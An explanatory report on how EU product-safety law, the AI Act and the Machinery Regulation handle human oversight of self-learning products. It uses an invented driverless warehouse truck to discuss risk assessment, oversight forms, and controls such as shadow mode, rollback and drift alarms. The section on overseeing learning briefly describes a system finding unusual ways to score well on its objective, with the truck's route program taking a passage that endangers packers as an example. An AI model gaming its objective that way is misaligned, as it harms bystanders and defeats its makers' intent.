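# Human oversight of self-learning products in EU law, from design through use

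## What is a self-learning product, and how does EU law check that a product is safe?

A self-learning product gets some of its behaviour from data, through machine learning, rather than all of it from rules that an engineer wrote. Examples include a car that recognises pedestrians, a medical scanner that marks suspicious tissue and a robot that picks fruit. Some of these products stop learning before they are sold, while others continue to learn as the customer uses them.

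European Union product law developed around goods that are finished when they leave the factory. The maker checks the product, declares that it meets the rules and sells it. Learned behaviour fits this scheme less easily because the maker cannot read it from a design drawing and it may change later. One safeguard is human oversight, meaning people's ability to understand, monitor, correct, override and stop a system, and their duty to use that ability. The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) found that product-safety law did not explicitly address such oversight for self-learning products. The law has changed since, but it still relies on the older method of checking products.

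### How a product learns

Machine learning starts from a model, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers (its parameters). Suppose a developer wants a model that finds people in camera images. The developer collects many images and has workers mark the people in each one. A training program then runs an image through the model, measures how far the output lies from the marked answer, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. It does this over the whole collection, usually many times. In symbols, the program looks for parameters θ that make the average error

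(1/n) Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

small, where x_i is one of n images, y_i is the marked answer, f_θ(x_i) is the model's output and L measures the difference between the two. Afterwards the developer tries the model on marked images that played no part in the training.

That trial produces a success rate. The developer can report that the model found, say, 99 of every 100 people in the test images, but usually cannot identify the rule it used to find them. The rate also holds only for images like those in the test. The European Commission gave the example of a system that detects objects well in ordinary light but badly in poor light, because the designers had not included data from dim surroundings. It also mentioned fruit-picking robots whose algorithms already classified fruit correctly more than 90% of the time, but which could still injure a person or an animal because of a gap in the data.

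After training, the maker can freeze the model, so that every unit sold computes the same output from the same input throughout its life. Alternatively, the maker can keep the model in the product frozen but continue training a copy on its own premises, and send customers a new version from time to time. Or it can let the product adjust its own parameters or rules during use, based on what its sensors record. A product may combine these approaches, with one part frozen and another adapting.

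The word "self-learning" suggests the last arrangement, but the Commission used it more broadly in 2020. In a footnote to its report, it explained that the term mostly meant that machines learn during training, and that they need not continue learning after deployment. In healthcare especially, they normally stop once training has ended. The Commission concluded from this that autonomous behaviour did not, at that stage, mean that products were performing tasks their developers had not foreseen. The broad sense suits a discussion of safety better, since a model that has stopped learning raises problems of its own. Learning after sale is the narrower case in which a product changes its own model or rules once it is on the market or in use. An update from the maker also changes the product after sale, but a person has decided on it and has had a chance to test it.

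It is hard to estimate how common learning after sale is among products sold in 2025 and 2026. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, compiles EU figures on dangerous products, but they are broken down by product type and place of origin, not by whether a product learns. Some household products learn in modest ways, such as a thermostat that adjusts to a household's hours or a robot vacuum cleaner that redraws its map when the furniture moves. Models with a safety task, such as finding pedestrians or reading a scan, seem mostly to be fixed when sold and to change only when the maker sends an update. If so, the 2020 footnote still describes safety-critical products fairly well, though it is less informative about other products.

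### An example: the warehouse truck

The example here is an invented product, a driverless truck that carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk and work. The truck has two learned parts.

The detector is a model that finds people in the images from the truck's cameras. When it detects a person in the path, the truck slows down or stops. The maker trained the detector before sale, and it changes only when the maker sends an update, a few times a year. The route program learns on site. It records how long each aisle takes at each hour of the day and shifts the truck towards the quicker ones, so after a month the truck behaves differently from an identical truck in another warehouse. The truck also has an emergency stop button, and a shift supervisor can follow all the trucks on a screen and halt any of them.

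### From risk assessment to CE marking

EU product law once set out technical details for each kind of product. That changed in 1985, according to Deli-Vidács (2024) in *The Blue Guide*, a presentation from the Commission's department for the internal market. Since then the law has stated the level of protection a product must reach and left the technical details to standards. A 2008 package, the New Legislative Framework, turned this method into a template with common definitions and procedures. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the New Legislative Framework* (2022), 23 EU laws followed the template by then, along with one delegated act (a rule the Commission adopts under powers given by an EU law). Most of these are sector laws, which each govern one kind of product, such as toys or lifts. The truck would come under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of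 the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation.

The maker begins with a risk assessment, which lists what could go wrong when people use the product as intended or in other ways the maker can foresee. For machinery, the assessment also covers foreseeable misuse, so the truck's maker has to consider both a worker who steps out from behind a rack and one who rides on the forks.

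The maker must then address those risks well enough to meet the essential requirements, which are the binding safety goals in a product law. The law lets the maker choose the technical means of meeting them. Because these requirements are not tied to a particular technology, they applied to products with machine learning before any of them mentioned it.

Goals of this kind can be vague, and European technical standards called harmonised standards add the detail. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited a harmonised standard, a product that follows it is presumed to conform to the requirements that the standard covers. Makers may choose another method, but then they have to show for themselves that it works. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standard-setting, warns in *Presumption of conformity* that even a cited standard may not cover every necessary aspect of a product.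 Standards also tend to arrive late. Ashton reports that the Commission acknowledged this in 2025 in its own evaluation of the standardisation system. For a new technology, makers can therefore have goals for years without an agreed way to meet them.

The next step is the conformity assessment, which shows before sale that the product meets the essential requirements. The maker usually carries it out alone for products of low or medium risk, but the law may require a notified body for riskier ones. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated after checking its competence and impartiality. Under the Machinery Regulation, for example, a category of machinery goes on the list with the strictest procedures if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition. These conditions include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty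 in the methods for assessing the risks of a new technology, either of which could easily apply to a machine that learns.

If the assessment succeeds, the maker signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product. The marking is the maker's own statement that the product meets all the requirements, though buyers often mistake it for an official seal of approval. It allows the product to circulate throughout the EU.

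Different rules apply to some products. Cars, trains and aircraft need an authority's approval, both for the whole vehicle and for individual components. Consumer goods that no sector law covers must still be safe under a general product-safety law.

### What happens after sale

The maker's duties continue once the truck is in the warehouse. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a maker that has reason to believe a machine does not comply must immediately correct it, withdraw it from the supply chain or recall it from users. If the machine presents a risk, the maker must also inform the national authorities. The maker must test samples of machines already on the market when the risks call for it. It must keep the technical file for at least ten years, and authorities can demand the source code if they need it to check compliance.

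Producers no longer have to rely on physical returns to recall a product. The Commission's 2020 report describes how a smartphone producer, recalling a dangerous device in 2017, sent out an update that cut the phones' battery capacity to zero so that people would stop using them.

Public authorities also carry out market surveillance, which ranges from reviewing paperwork to testing products in laboratories, but they check few products. According to figures that Ashton cites, they checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before. That is about 46,000 products in a Union of about 450 million people. The Commission calls market surveillance "insufficient". In spring 2025, authorities searched for dangerous toys and small electronic devices on four large online marketplaces, and 84% of the products they sent to laboratories turned out to be dangerous. These products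 were already under suspicion, so the figure does not describe the market as a whole, but it suggests how much routine checks can miss. Authorities that check so few products will seldom check the same machine again a year later to see whether its behaviour has changed.

### Where the method assumes that behaviour stays fixed

The maker assesses the risks of the product as it stands, together with the uses it can foresee, and the later steps up to the CE marking rely on that assessment. The European Commission wrote in 2020 that if a product's behaviour cannot be fully determined in advance, the assessment "may no longer reflect the use, functioning or behaviour of the product". In its 2022 evaluation of the 2008 framework, the Commission wrote that the framework assesses products when they are placed on the market and does not address changes after people have started to use them. It included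 continuous learning, software updates and repairs among the sources of such changes.

Learning after sale can still be legal and possible to assess. Makers already have to consider how people will use a product throughout its lifetime, and the Machinery Regulation's definition of "lifetime" includes digital modifications that the maker foresees. The truck's maker could confine the route program to a fixed set of aisles and a top speed, then assess the worst route the program could choose. That assessment would hold however much the truck learned within those limits. The method works poorly when the maker cannot set limits on the learning in advance. For those cases, the law needs a test of when a change requires a new assessment.

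The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep mass-produced machines in conformity, taking account of changes in the design or the production process. This approach also assumes that all units of a model are alike, so that a sample can represent the rest. A hundred trucks that have each learned to work in a different warehouse are no longer alike in this sense, so testing one gives weaker evidence about the others.

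The Commission has known about the general problem for some time. Its *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of the New Legislative Framework* (2022) suggested that the EU might need "a more dynamic notion of compliance", mainly for repaired and remanufactured goods. According to the REFIT Scoreboard's *New Legislative Framework for Products*, a Commission page that tracks the review of EU laws, the proposals for the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation both departed from the framework to deal with changes to products already in service. The Commission scheduled a revision of the framework itself for the third quarter of 2026, as part of a planned European Product Act.

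### How behaviour departs from what the maker assessed

Most obviously, a risk assessment can become outdated because the product changes. Suppose the truck's route program starts using a passage beside the packing tables because it saves forty seconds before lunch. Packers step backwards into that passage all morning. If the maker assumed in its risk assessment that trucks would keep to the main aisles, the assessment no longer describes the truck. An update from the maker can have the same effect. A new version of the detector may recognise people behind shelving more reliably but, as a result of the retraining, recognise people on ladders less reliably.

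A product can also start to behave wrongly when nothing in it has changed. Suppose the warehouse installs dimmer lamps and issues dark winter jackets to the staff. The detector has the same parameters as on the day of sale, but it now receives images unlike those it was trained and tested on, and it misses more people. Engineers call this distribution shift. It can affect a system that no longer learns, so the Commission's remark that systems normally stop learning after training does not rule out the problem. Nor would a legal test based on modifications to the product cover it, since the product has not been modified. Someone has to compare the detector's performance on site with its performance in the original test, and the warehouse's staff are better placed than the maker to notice changes such as the new jackets.

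The hardest case to notice is feedback, where a product's outputs shape the data from which it later learns. Suppose the maker improves the detector with images from customers' warehouses, and the trucks save an image whenever the detector reports a person. The trucks meet 1,000 people, of whom 950 are standing and 50 are crouching to reach a low shelf. The detector finds 98% of those standing (931) but only 60% of those crouching (30), so the trucks save 961 images. Crouching people made up 5% of the people the trucks met but make up only about 3% of the new training data, so the next version has fewer examples of the posture this version detects poorly. Testing the detector against the saved images would not reveal the problem, because they show only people it found.

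The route program can make a similar mistake. If a broken door made one aisle slow during the first week, the program sends the truck elsewhere, collects no more times from that aisle and keeps treating it as slow after the door is mended. This wastes some time but harms nobody. It becomes a safety matter if staff notice that no trucks come through and start walking through the aisle, and the program later sends the truck back there because the other routes have filled up.

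## What did the Commission find missing in 2020, and which legislative options followed?

On 19 February 2020 the Commission published two documents on artificial intelligence. The report on safety and liability, COM(2020) 64, examined whether existing law could cope with the technology. The *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* put ideas for new rules out to consultation. The report had noted a gap in human oversight, and the Commission compared several ways of requiring it before proposing two regulations fourteen months later. Human oversight was now a duty in a draft law.

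### What the report found

The European Commission reasoned that the existing duties of risk assessment, instructions and warnings already cover the risks of autonomy when the maker can determine a product's behaviour before sale. It thought a learning product with less predictable behaviour might need a new assessment, but only if that behaviour had altered the use the maker originally intended and the change affected compliance with the safety requirements.

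Because the first condition depends on intended use, it can miss a dangerous change in how a product does its job. When the warehouse truck starts driving past the packing tables, it is still carrying pallets through a warehouse, so its intended use is arguably the same.

A machine that learns may make decisions that deviate from what its producers intended, and therefore from what its users expect. The Commission saw this as a question of human control and said people should be able to choose whether and how they delegate decisions to a machine. It took this idea from its High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of 52 advisers. It found that the "existing Union product safety legislation does not explicitly address the human oversight" of AI products that learn. Some summaries reverse this finding and say that the old law did address oversight.

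The Commission added in a footnote that existing law could still require oversight, which "may be necessary in a given situation" because of the general duties that apply when a product goes on the market. If the truck could be safe only with someone able to stop it, its maker already had to make that possible. But no rule explicitly required oversight or indicated how much a product needed, so an authority would have had to argue each case from general principles.

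The Commission was cautious about the remedy. It wrote that the relevant laws "may foresee specific requirements for human oversight, as a safeguard", from design through the rest of the lifecycle. In EU English "foresee" usually means "provide for", so the sentence describes something legislators could do. The Commission offered the whole report as material for discussion.

The report mentions oversight again in a passage on opacity, the difficulty of tracing how a model arrived at its output. There the Commission listed oversight, "when relevant", beside transparency, robustness and accountability. It was thinking mainly of enforcement after something has gone wrong, which is a different task from control during use. An accident investigator needs a record of what the cameras detected and what the supervisor saw, while a supervisor who has to halt a truck needs a live picture and a stop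 button.

### The ideas that came with it

The report contains several other proposals relevant to learning products. The most ambitious was a new risk assessment whenever a product changes in important ways during its life, for example when it takes on a function the maker had not foreseen. The Commission cited railway law as a precedent. Under that law, anyone who proposes a change to the railway system that may affect safety must follow a set procedure, and an independent body must write a safety assessment report if the change is significant.

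The railway precedent fits updates better than learning after sale, because on a railway somebody proposes the change. The truck's new route emerges from a month of recorded travel times without anyone proposing it, so somebody has to notice the change before assessing it. The Commission left the assessment to "the appropriate economic operator" without specifying whether that meant the maker, the software supplier or the business using the machine.

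It also suggested stronger requirements on instructions and warnings, and features that would prevent people from uploading software that affects safety. The Radio Equipment Directive offered a model for such features, since it lets the Commission require that certain classes of equipment stay compliant when someone loads new software. These features would stop a warehouse technician from installing an untested detector, but they wouldn't stop a route program from changing itself.

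The Commission also asked whether the law should require mechanisms to maintain data quality throughout a product's use. This would be relevant to the truck, whose detector is confused by dim lamps and dark jackets. It also considered requiring developers to disclose design parameters and information about their datasets after an accident. It concluded that the gaps needed attention in the Machinery Directive, the General Product Safety Directive, the Radio Equipment Directive and the New Legislative Framework.

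### The White Paper, Parliament and the consultation

The report dealt with product law, while the White Paper dealt with AI as such. *European strategy for artificial intelligence* (2020), an analysis by the think tank cep, lists three main options from a leaked earlier draft of the White Paper: a voluntary label, requirements for public authorities, and mandatory requirements for high-risk applications. In the published version, the Commission favoured mandatory requirements for high-risk applications and a voluntary label for the rest. An application would normally count as high-risk only if both its sector and its use were risky.

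The White Paper's requirements for such applications covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces). The Commission outlined four possible forms of human oversight, from human approval of each decision to limits built in at the design stage.

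Parliament went further on 20 October 2020, in a resolution on the ethics of AI with a draft regulation attached. It wanted makers and users of high-risk technologies to guarantee full human oversight at any time, and people to be able to regain full control when needed, including by altering or halting the technology. The resolution did not bind the Commission, but it set out what Parliament would look for in a proposal.

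"Full" oversight is difficult to apply to a machine that acts quickly. The truck's detector processes images faster than anyone could review them, so "full" can only sensibly mean that a person can step in at any moment. The demand for a return of control is easier to test, because an inspector can press the stop button, measure how long the truck takes to halt, and check whether a worker can then move it by hand.

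Parliament and the European Commission both listed human oversight as a requirement, but Parliament's list also included social responsibility, gender equality, environmental sustainability, privacy and a right to redress. In its *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the AI Act, which compared the legislative options, the Commission explained that it had left out the first three because it considered them too vague or too hard to put into operation. It considered privacy and redress a matter for other laws.

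The public consultation on the White Paper drew comments from more than 1,250 stakeholders. Human oversight was "very important" to 63% of respondents and "important" to another 22%, while 3% thought it unimportant. Only clear liability and safety rules scored higher, with 72% for "very important"; the four remaining items scored between 55% and 62%. Hardly anyone who took part objected to oversight in principle. However, the figures are weak evidence of priorities because respondents rated every item highly, and they cover only people and organisations that chose to answer.

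Respondents were more clearly divided on which systems the new rules should cover. While 42.5% supported limiting the rules to high-risk applications, 30.6% had doubts. Small and medium-sized businesses favoured the limit by 51% to 21%, and large businesses and research institutions also tended to favour it. More civil society organisations opposed it than supported it, and several warned about loopholes for applications classed as low-risk.

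There was less support for leaving the law unchanged. Among the smaller businesses, 16% thought existing legislation was sufficient, 37% saw gaps in it and 40% wanted new legislation. Only 2% of academic and research institutions found the existing law sufficient. Large companies and business associations made up about twice as large a share of the satisfied respondents as of all respondents.

### Five options for a law on AI

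In July 2020 the Commission published a first outline of its options. The news report *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (Agence Europe, 2020) describes four, ranging from the status quo to binding criteria for every application. By April 2021 the Commission was comparing five options with a baseline of no new AI law.

The legislative options differed mainly in who would have to comply. All except the sector-by-sector option, which allowed for tailoring, used the same five requirements: data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy with robustness and security.

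| Option | Makers' duty to provide for oversight | Users' duty to exercise it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label | Only for makers who join | None |
| 2. Sector-by-sector law | Set separately in each law | Set separately for each use |
| 3. One risk-based law | For all high-risk systems | For professional users of high-risk systems |
| 3+. The same, plus codes of conduct | As in option 3; voluntary codes for other systems | As in option 3 |
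| 4. One law for all AI | For every AI system | For professional users of any AI system |

Under the voluntary label, a maker who joined would have accepted binding requirements. National authorities could have suspended the label, or imposed fines for serious or repeated breaches. Firms that stayed out would have had no new costs. The European Commission thought it impractical to bind users through a label that only the maker had chosen. This is a serious weakness for oversight, because the warehouse could leave nobody watching the supervisor's screen even if the truck's maker supplied one. The Commission saw some value in the label as a gradual step that might increase trust, but thought it would not provide enough legal certainty to create a single market.

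The sector-by-sector option came closest to the suggestion in the 2020 report, where the Commission had referred to "the relevant Union pieces of legislation". Legislators could have matched oversight to the products each law covered and placed duties on users where these made sense. But the Commission listed 19 product laws that it would have to review, from toys and lifts to aircraft and railways, and further laws would have had to cover uses such as recruitment. Laws might have defined AI differently, and several could have applied to the same system. The costs would have depended on what each law required. The Commission also expected the work to take a long and unpredictable time and saw no common platform through which the various authorities could cooperate.

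The Commission needed a way to identify high-risk systems for the single risk-based law. It proposed to treat AI in a safety component as high-risk if a third party already had to assess the product, and to list other high-risk uses separately. It rejected the broad sectors that the White Paper and Parliament had favoured, since software that manages court documents is low-risk even though justice is a sensitive field. It also decided against letting providers judge the risk of their own systems under general criteria. That approach might have covered uses missing from the list, but it would have left companies unsure whether the law applied to them.

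In the memorandum attached to its AI Act proposal, the Commission estimated that compliance under this approach would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. Users would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on the time needed for human oversight, where the use called for it. Over five years, oversight would cost them €25,000 to €40,000, several times what the maker would spend on compliance.

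At an assumed labour cost of €40 an hour, the annual sum pays for only 125 to 200 hours of attention, or roughly three to four hours a week in the middle of the range. That would cover regular checks of the truck's routes and alarms, but not a person who watches throughout every shift. The estimate therefore fits a fleet with one shared supervisor much better than constant supervision of a single machine.

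A law for all AI would have applied the same duties to systems that could do little harm, so a spam filter would have needed the same oversight arrangements as a surgical robot. The Commission estimated that between 5% and 15% of AI applications were high-risk, so this option would have covered roughly seven to twenty times as many systems as a law limited to those applications. The civil society groups that opposed such a limit came closest to supporting this option. Their worry about loopholes was reasonable, because any list of high-risk uses leaves something out, but the Commission wanted to regulate only where the risk made it strictly necessary.

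The Commission chose option 3+, which kept the binding rules for high-risk systems and let industry write codes of conduct for the others. The codes would have been voluntary, but breaking one after signing up could have counted as an unfair commercial practice. Oversight of a learning product not classed as high-risk would therefore have depended on what its maker chose to promise and what the general safety duties already required.

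### Four options for machinery

The Commission was revising the Machinery Directive of 2006 at the same time. Its *Impact Assessment* (2021) for that revision applied the 2020 report's concern about outdated risk assessments to actual machines. The directive did not require control systems to prevent unsafe and unpredictable outcomes while a machine learns. It also assumed that every moving machine has a driver or operator, whether on board, walking alongside or at a remote control. Products already emerging included robots similar to the invented truck, which follow a worker through a warehouse and memorise the routes.

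Option 0 was to take no new action and let standards develop as usual. Under option 1, the Commission would have left the directive unchanged, pushed for agreement on a revised official guide, and asked the standards bodies to address the new technologies. Option 2 would have turned the directive into a regulation with clearer definitions and less paperwork, but the same safety requirements.

In each of these cases, only standards written under the old requirements could have provided for oversight of learning machines. The Commission doubted that such standards would achieve much, because the parties who negotiate them tend to agree on narrow readings of the law.

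Option 3 combined the simplifications with new safety requirements. Makers of machines that use machine learning would have to "plan out or at least frame" all potential future states of the machine in their first risk assessment. The Commission would also add driverless machines and remote supervisory stations to the law. Machinery with AI that performs a safety function would always need third-party assessment.

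The word "frame" makes the first requirement workable, since a maker can meet it by setting limits on the learning, such as the truck's permitted aisles and top speed. The designer exercises this oversight largely in advance. The supervisory station adds human oversight during use, but only for machines that move around by themselves. A stationary robot that learns how to grip parts would come under the first requirement but not the second.

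Most stakeholders thought the directive already took enough account of innovation, and industry was not pressing for such rules. Some stakeholders were concerned about AI and autonomous machines, however, and some changed their minds during the discussions. Some member states and other stakeholders favoured third-party assessment for high-risk machines. Respondents to the public consultation were divided on whether manufacturers' own checks caused safety problems.

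A few manufacturers estimated that major changes to the requirements for new technologies could cost them, on average, a one-off sum of up to 8% of annual turnover. The standards bodies added that such changes would mean checking about 800 existing standards. The European Commission used both points against a complete overhaul of the directive, which it had discarded at the outset. The 8% figure is therefore a poor guide to the cost of option 3, which involves targeted changes, and it comes from these few companies, which have an interest in the result. It does help to explain why the Commission kept the additions narrow in a sector where 98% of firms are small or medium-sized.

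In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) on machinery, the European Commission chose option 3. It considered that option 0 left the problems unsolved and that option 1 would achieve little. Option 2 would have saved manufacturers money without reducing the number of unsafe machines. The Commission accepted option 3's higher compliance costs in return for safer products and rules better suited to later technology.

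The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal panel that checks the quality of such studies, reviewed drafts of both assessments. It gave the AI study, *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence*, a positive opinion at the second attempt. It gave the machinery study, *Impact assessment / Revision of the Machinery Directive*, a positive opinion with reservations.

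### The choice of April 2021

On 21 April 2021 the Commission proposed both a horizontal AI Act, which would apply across sectors, and a new regulation on machinery. The AI Act proposal included explicit duties of human oversight. The machinery proposal set out new requirements on cybersecurity, contact between people and machines, evolving behaviour and the traceability of software, but covered supervision mainly in its rules for autonomous mobile machines.

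Article 9 of the machinery proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202* (2023), sets the boundary between the AI Act and the machinery law. Where the AI Act's requirements applied to an AI system inside a machine, the machinery law would govern only the safe integration of that system into the whole machine. The Commission planned a single conformity assessment under the machinery rules so that manufacturers would not have to go through two. Legislators altered this division in the final texts and partly reversed it in 2026, when they returned to sector rules.

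The proposals were also linked through third-party assessment. The Commission put machinery with AI that ensures a safety function on the list for compulsory third-party assessment, and that assessment made the AI in a safety component high-risk under the AI Act. The truck's detector, which stops the vehicle when a person is in the way, would have qualified as high-risk and so needed human oversight. The route program was a harder case because its maker could have described it as a time-saving tool with no safety function, even though it is the part that keeps learning after sale and that sent the truck past the packing tables. If that argument succeeded, the AI Act's oversight duties would not have covered the route program, and the packers would have had to rely on the machinery law's requirement that the maker assess evolving behaviour in advance.

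## How is human oversight built into a product from design through use?

The proposals of April 2021 required human oversight of high-risk systems such as the truck's detector but largely left open what the overseers would do. Oversight could mean approving each movement, watching the trucks on a screen, reading the logs at the end of the week or setting a speed limit before the trucks leave the factory, and each of these prevents different accidents.

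### Forms of oversight

The High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) distinguished three forms of human oversight in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), a questionnaire that organisations can use to check their own systems. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. A human on the loop can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it. The group added that intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable.

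In its White Paper, the European Commission sorted oversight by when a person acts. A person may review an output before it takes effect, as when only an official may reject a social security claim. A person may also review it afterwards, for instance when software has rejected a credit card application. A person may monitor the system while it runs and intervene at once, for example with a stop button in a driverless car. Designers may also set limits in advance, such as requiring the car to stop when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable.

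One product can combine several of these kinds of oversight. The truck's emergency button and the supervisor's screen are for live monitoring, its top speed is a limit set during design, and reading the route log is a review after the fact. Approving a new version of the detector resembles reviewing an output before it takes effect, except that the approver judges millions of future outputs at once.

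The meaning of the expert group's terms has changed. In guidance from AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, a human on the loop reviews actions after the system has carried them out. The agency does not particularly recommend this for high-risk systems, because the harm may be hard to reverse, and usually prefers a human in the loop. That suits its two examples, an insulin pump for which a doctor validates each dose and a program that proposes amounts of public aid, because both leave time for a decision. A moving truck leaves too little time. A contract that requires "a human on the loop" could oblige the warehouse to staff a live screen or only to read last week's log, so it is safer to state when the person acts and what they can do.

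DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on human oversight, divides the measures into retrospective review, continuous monitoring and intervention triggered by an alert. DIN, the German standards institute, took comments on the draft until 7 October 2026. Alerts are attractive for a large fleet because nobody has to watch a machine until it sends one. But the machine must first detect that something is wrong, so if the truck's detector misses a person completely, it sends no alert. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on automated decisions, warns that such systems often cannot reliably assess their own limits. Even high uncertainty may not lead to a handover unless the designer has built in a mechanism for it.

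### How far the truck travels before anyone reacts

The invented warehouse truck shows how little a supervisor can do in an emergency. Suppose it drives at 2 m/s, slightly faster than a brisk walk, and the supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to notice a person on the screen and press the button. The truck covers

2 m/s × 1.5 s = 3 m

before braking starts. If the brakes reduce its speed by 1 m/s every second, it needs another 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 m to stop. A worker who steps out from behind a rack 2 m ahead has no chance, and the calculation generously assumes that the supervisor was looking at that truck.

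Automatic braking is much quicker but may still be too slow. If the detector takes 0.2 seconds, the truck travels 0.4 m before braking and needs another 2 m to stop, so it still hits the worker, though at less than half its original speed. At 1 m/s, the same detector and brakes would stop it within 0.7 m. The maker therefore has to build the protection into the truck, in this case by combining the detector with a lower speed limit near the ends of racks.

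The supervisor can deal with hazards that develop over minutes, such as a spill, a truck parked across a fire exit or a fleet that has started to drive past the packing tables. The draft standard has separate clauses on the time available to react and on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. According to the AI HLEG, the less people can oversee a system, the more extensive testing and the stricter governance it needs, other things being equal. The truck's detector and brakes therefore need thorough testing before anyone relies on them. The EDPS similarly wrote that oversight should complement a sound system, not make up for a weak one.

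### Overseeing what the product learns

Stopping a truck does not change what it has learned. If the supervisor halts it beside the packing tables and restarts it, the route program will choose that passage again, because it still holds the travel times that made the passage attractive. People need a live view and a way to stop the machine to oversee what it does, but overseeing what it learns requires a record of what has changed and a way to refuse or undo the change.

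ALTAI touches on the second in a single question. It asks whether an organisation took "specific oversight and control measures to reflect the self-learning or autonomous nature" of its system. The AI HLEG published ALTAI in July 2020, five months after the Commission's report. The question comes without examples, and the self-assessment is voluntary.

The glossary equates self-learning with self-supervised learning, a training method in which a system finds patterns in data without human labels. Under that definition, the truck's detector would not count as self-learning, because people labelled its training images, and it would make no difference whether a product kept learning after sale.

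Some of the group's other questions are more helpful. It asks developers of systems that keep learning in operation to consider whether the system might find "novel or unusual methods to score well on its objective function". The passage beside the packing tables is a modest example, since the route program is optimized only for short travel times and does not factor in packers who step backwards. The group also asks for a mechanism to judge when a system has changed enough to need a new safety review. It leaves the engineering to the maker, who can use several controls.

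### Controls over learning

The simplest control is to freeze the safety functions. The maker lists every function whose failure could injure someone and stores its parameters where the learning software cannot change them. It also records a checksum, a short code computed from the parameters that almost certainly changes if any of them does. Each time the truck starts, it recomputes the checksum and stays parked if the result differs from the recorded one. However, a frozen detector cannot adapt to dark winter jackets. Freezing may also protect less than it seems to, because another part of the truck's software may still be learning. For example, the route program could send the truck down a badly lit aisle where the unchanged detector misses more people.

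For the parts that do learn, the maker can set fixed limits that those parts cannot change. The route program proposes a route, and a separate, conventionally written program compares each stretch with a map of permitted aisles and speeds. The truck sets off only if every stretch complies; otherwise, it waits and alerts the supervisor. *Recital 73* of the AI Act explains the law's oversight duties and recommends, where appropriate, built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself".

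A program that searches for time savings will tend to use any route its limits allow, so the maker should assume that the truck will regularly take the worst of them. The limits also cover only dangers that somebody thought of. For example, if the map shows the packing passage as a normal aisle, the check will let the truck through.

Before an update takes over, the maker can test it in what engineers call shadow mode, without letting it act. The new detector runs on the truck alongside the old one and receives the same images, but only the old detector's output reaches the brakes. The truck saves the images on which the two disagree, and people decide which version was right. After a few weeks, the maker knows a good deal about how the new version performs in real warehouses, without having relied on it for anyone's safety.

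If both versions miss the same person, shadow mode shows no disagreement, so the maker needs another source of evidence, such as a laser scanner or a random sample of images for people to check. Shadow mode is also less useful for the route program, because the maker cannot observe how packers would react to the traffic if no truck drives the route.

The next control is human approval before release. The maker should set the pass mark before the tests begin and give the approver separate results for different postures, clothing and lighting. An average could hide the fact that a retrained detector has become better at detecting people behind shelving but worse at detecting people on ladders. To enforce a refusal, the maker can configure the trucks to accept only versions that carry the approver's digital signature.

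If a new version performs badly in use, rollback restores the previous one. The truck keeps the last approved version in memory. On command it stops, loads that version, verifies the checksum and starts again. For the route program, the maker also has to save the learned travel times at intervals, or there will be nothing to restore. But after a rollback the program will relearn the same route for as long as the passage saves forty seconds, so someone must pause the learning or take the passage off the map. Rollback doesn't fix the problem with winter jackets either, since the old detector has the same problem.

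The problem with the jackets requires a drift alarm, which warns people when a product's surroundings or behaviour have moved away from what the maker tested. During testing, the maker records typical values, such as the brightness of the images, the detector's confidence scores and the number of people it reports per hour. The truck calculates the same values every day and sends a warning if they differ too much from the recorded ones. The AI HLEG suggests automated checks of this kind on both inputs and outputs. For the route program, the truck could simply notify the supervisor whenever it uses a passage for the first time.

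Such an alarm would probably catch dimmer lamps, but it might not catch the jackets, because the truck has no record of the people it failed to detect. The maker can measure misses more directly by saving images at random moments, as well as when the detector reports a person, and paying people to check them. This also keeps more images of crouching people in the training data. Alternatively, a worker in a dark jacket could walk a set course in front of each truck once a week. Setting the alarm's threshold takes judgement, because staff soon ignore an alarm that goes off every day.

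### How many trials an update needs

An approver needs evidence, and it takes more of it than one might expect. Suppose testers put a person in front of the truck n times, each trial independent of the others, and the detector never misses. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

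(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Zero misses in n trials therefore bounds the miss rate at about 3/n.

To show a miss rate under 1 in 1,000, the maker needs about 3,000 trials without a miss. Allowing for one miss raises that to about 4,700. Retraining can change the detector's behaviour in any situation, so results for the old version are weak evidence about the new one, and the maker has to start the count again with each update. Weekly updates would require 52 × 3,000 = 156,000 trials a year. If each trial takes one minute of someone walking in front of a truck, that is 2,600 hours a year, well over one full-time job.

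The number of trials needed is probably higher, because 3,000 frames from one video of the same worker are not independent trials. If 5% of the people in the trials are crouching, only 150 trials cover that posture, and finding no misses would only show that its miss rate is below 2%. A rate of 1 in 1,000 is also lenient, since a fleet that meets 1,000 people a day could miss one daily. Showing a rate under 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials per update. Some bad versions will also pass. If all 52 weekly versions had a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, two or three would probably get through 3,000 trials without a miss.

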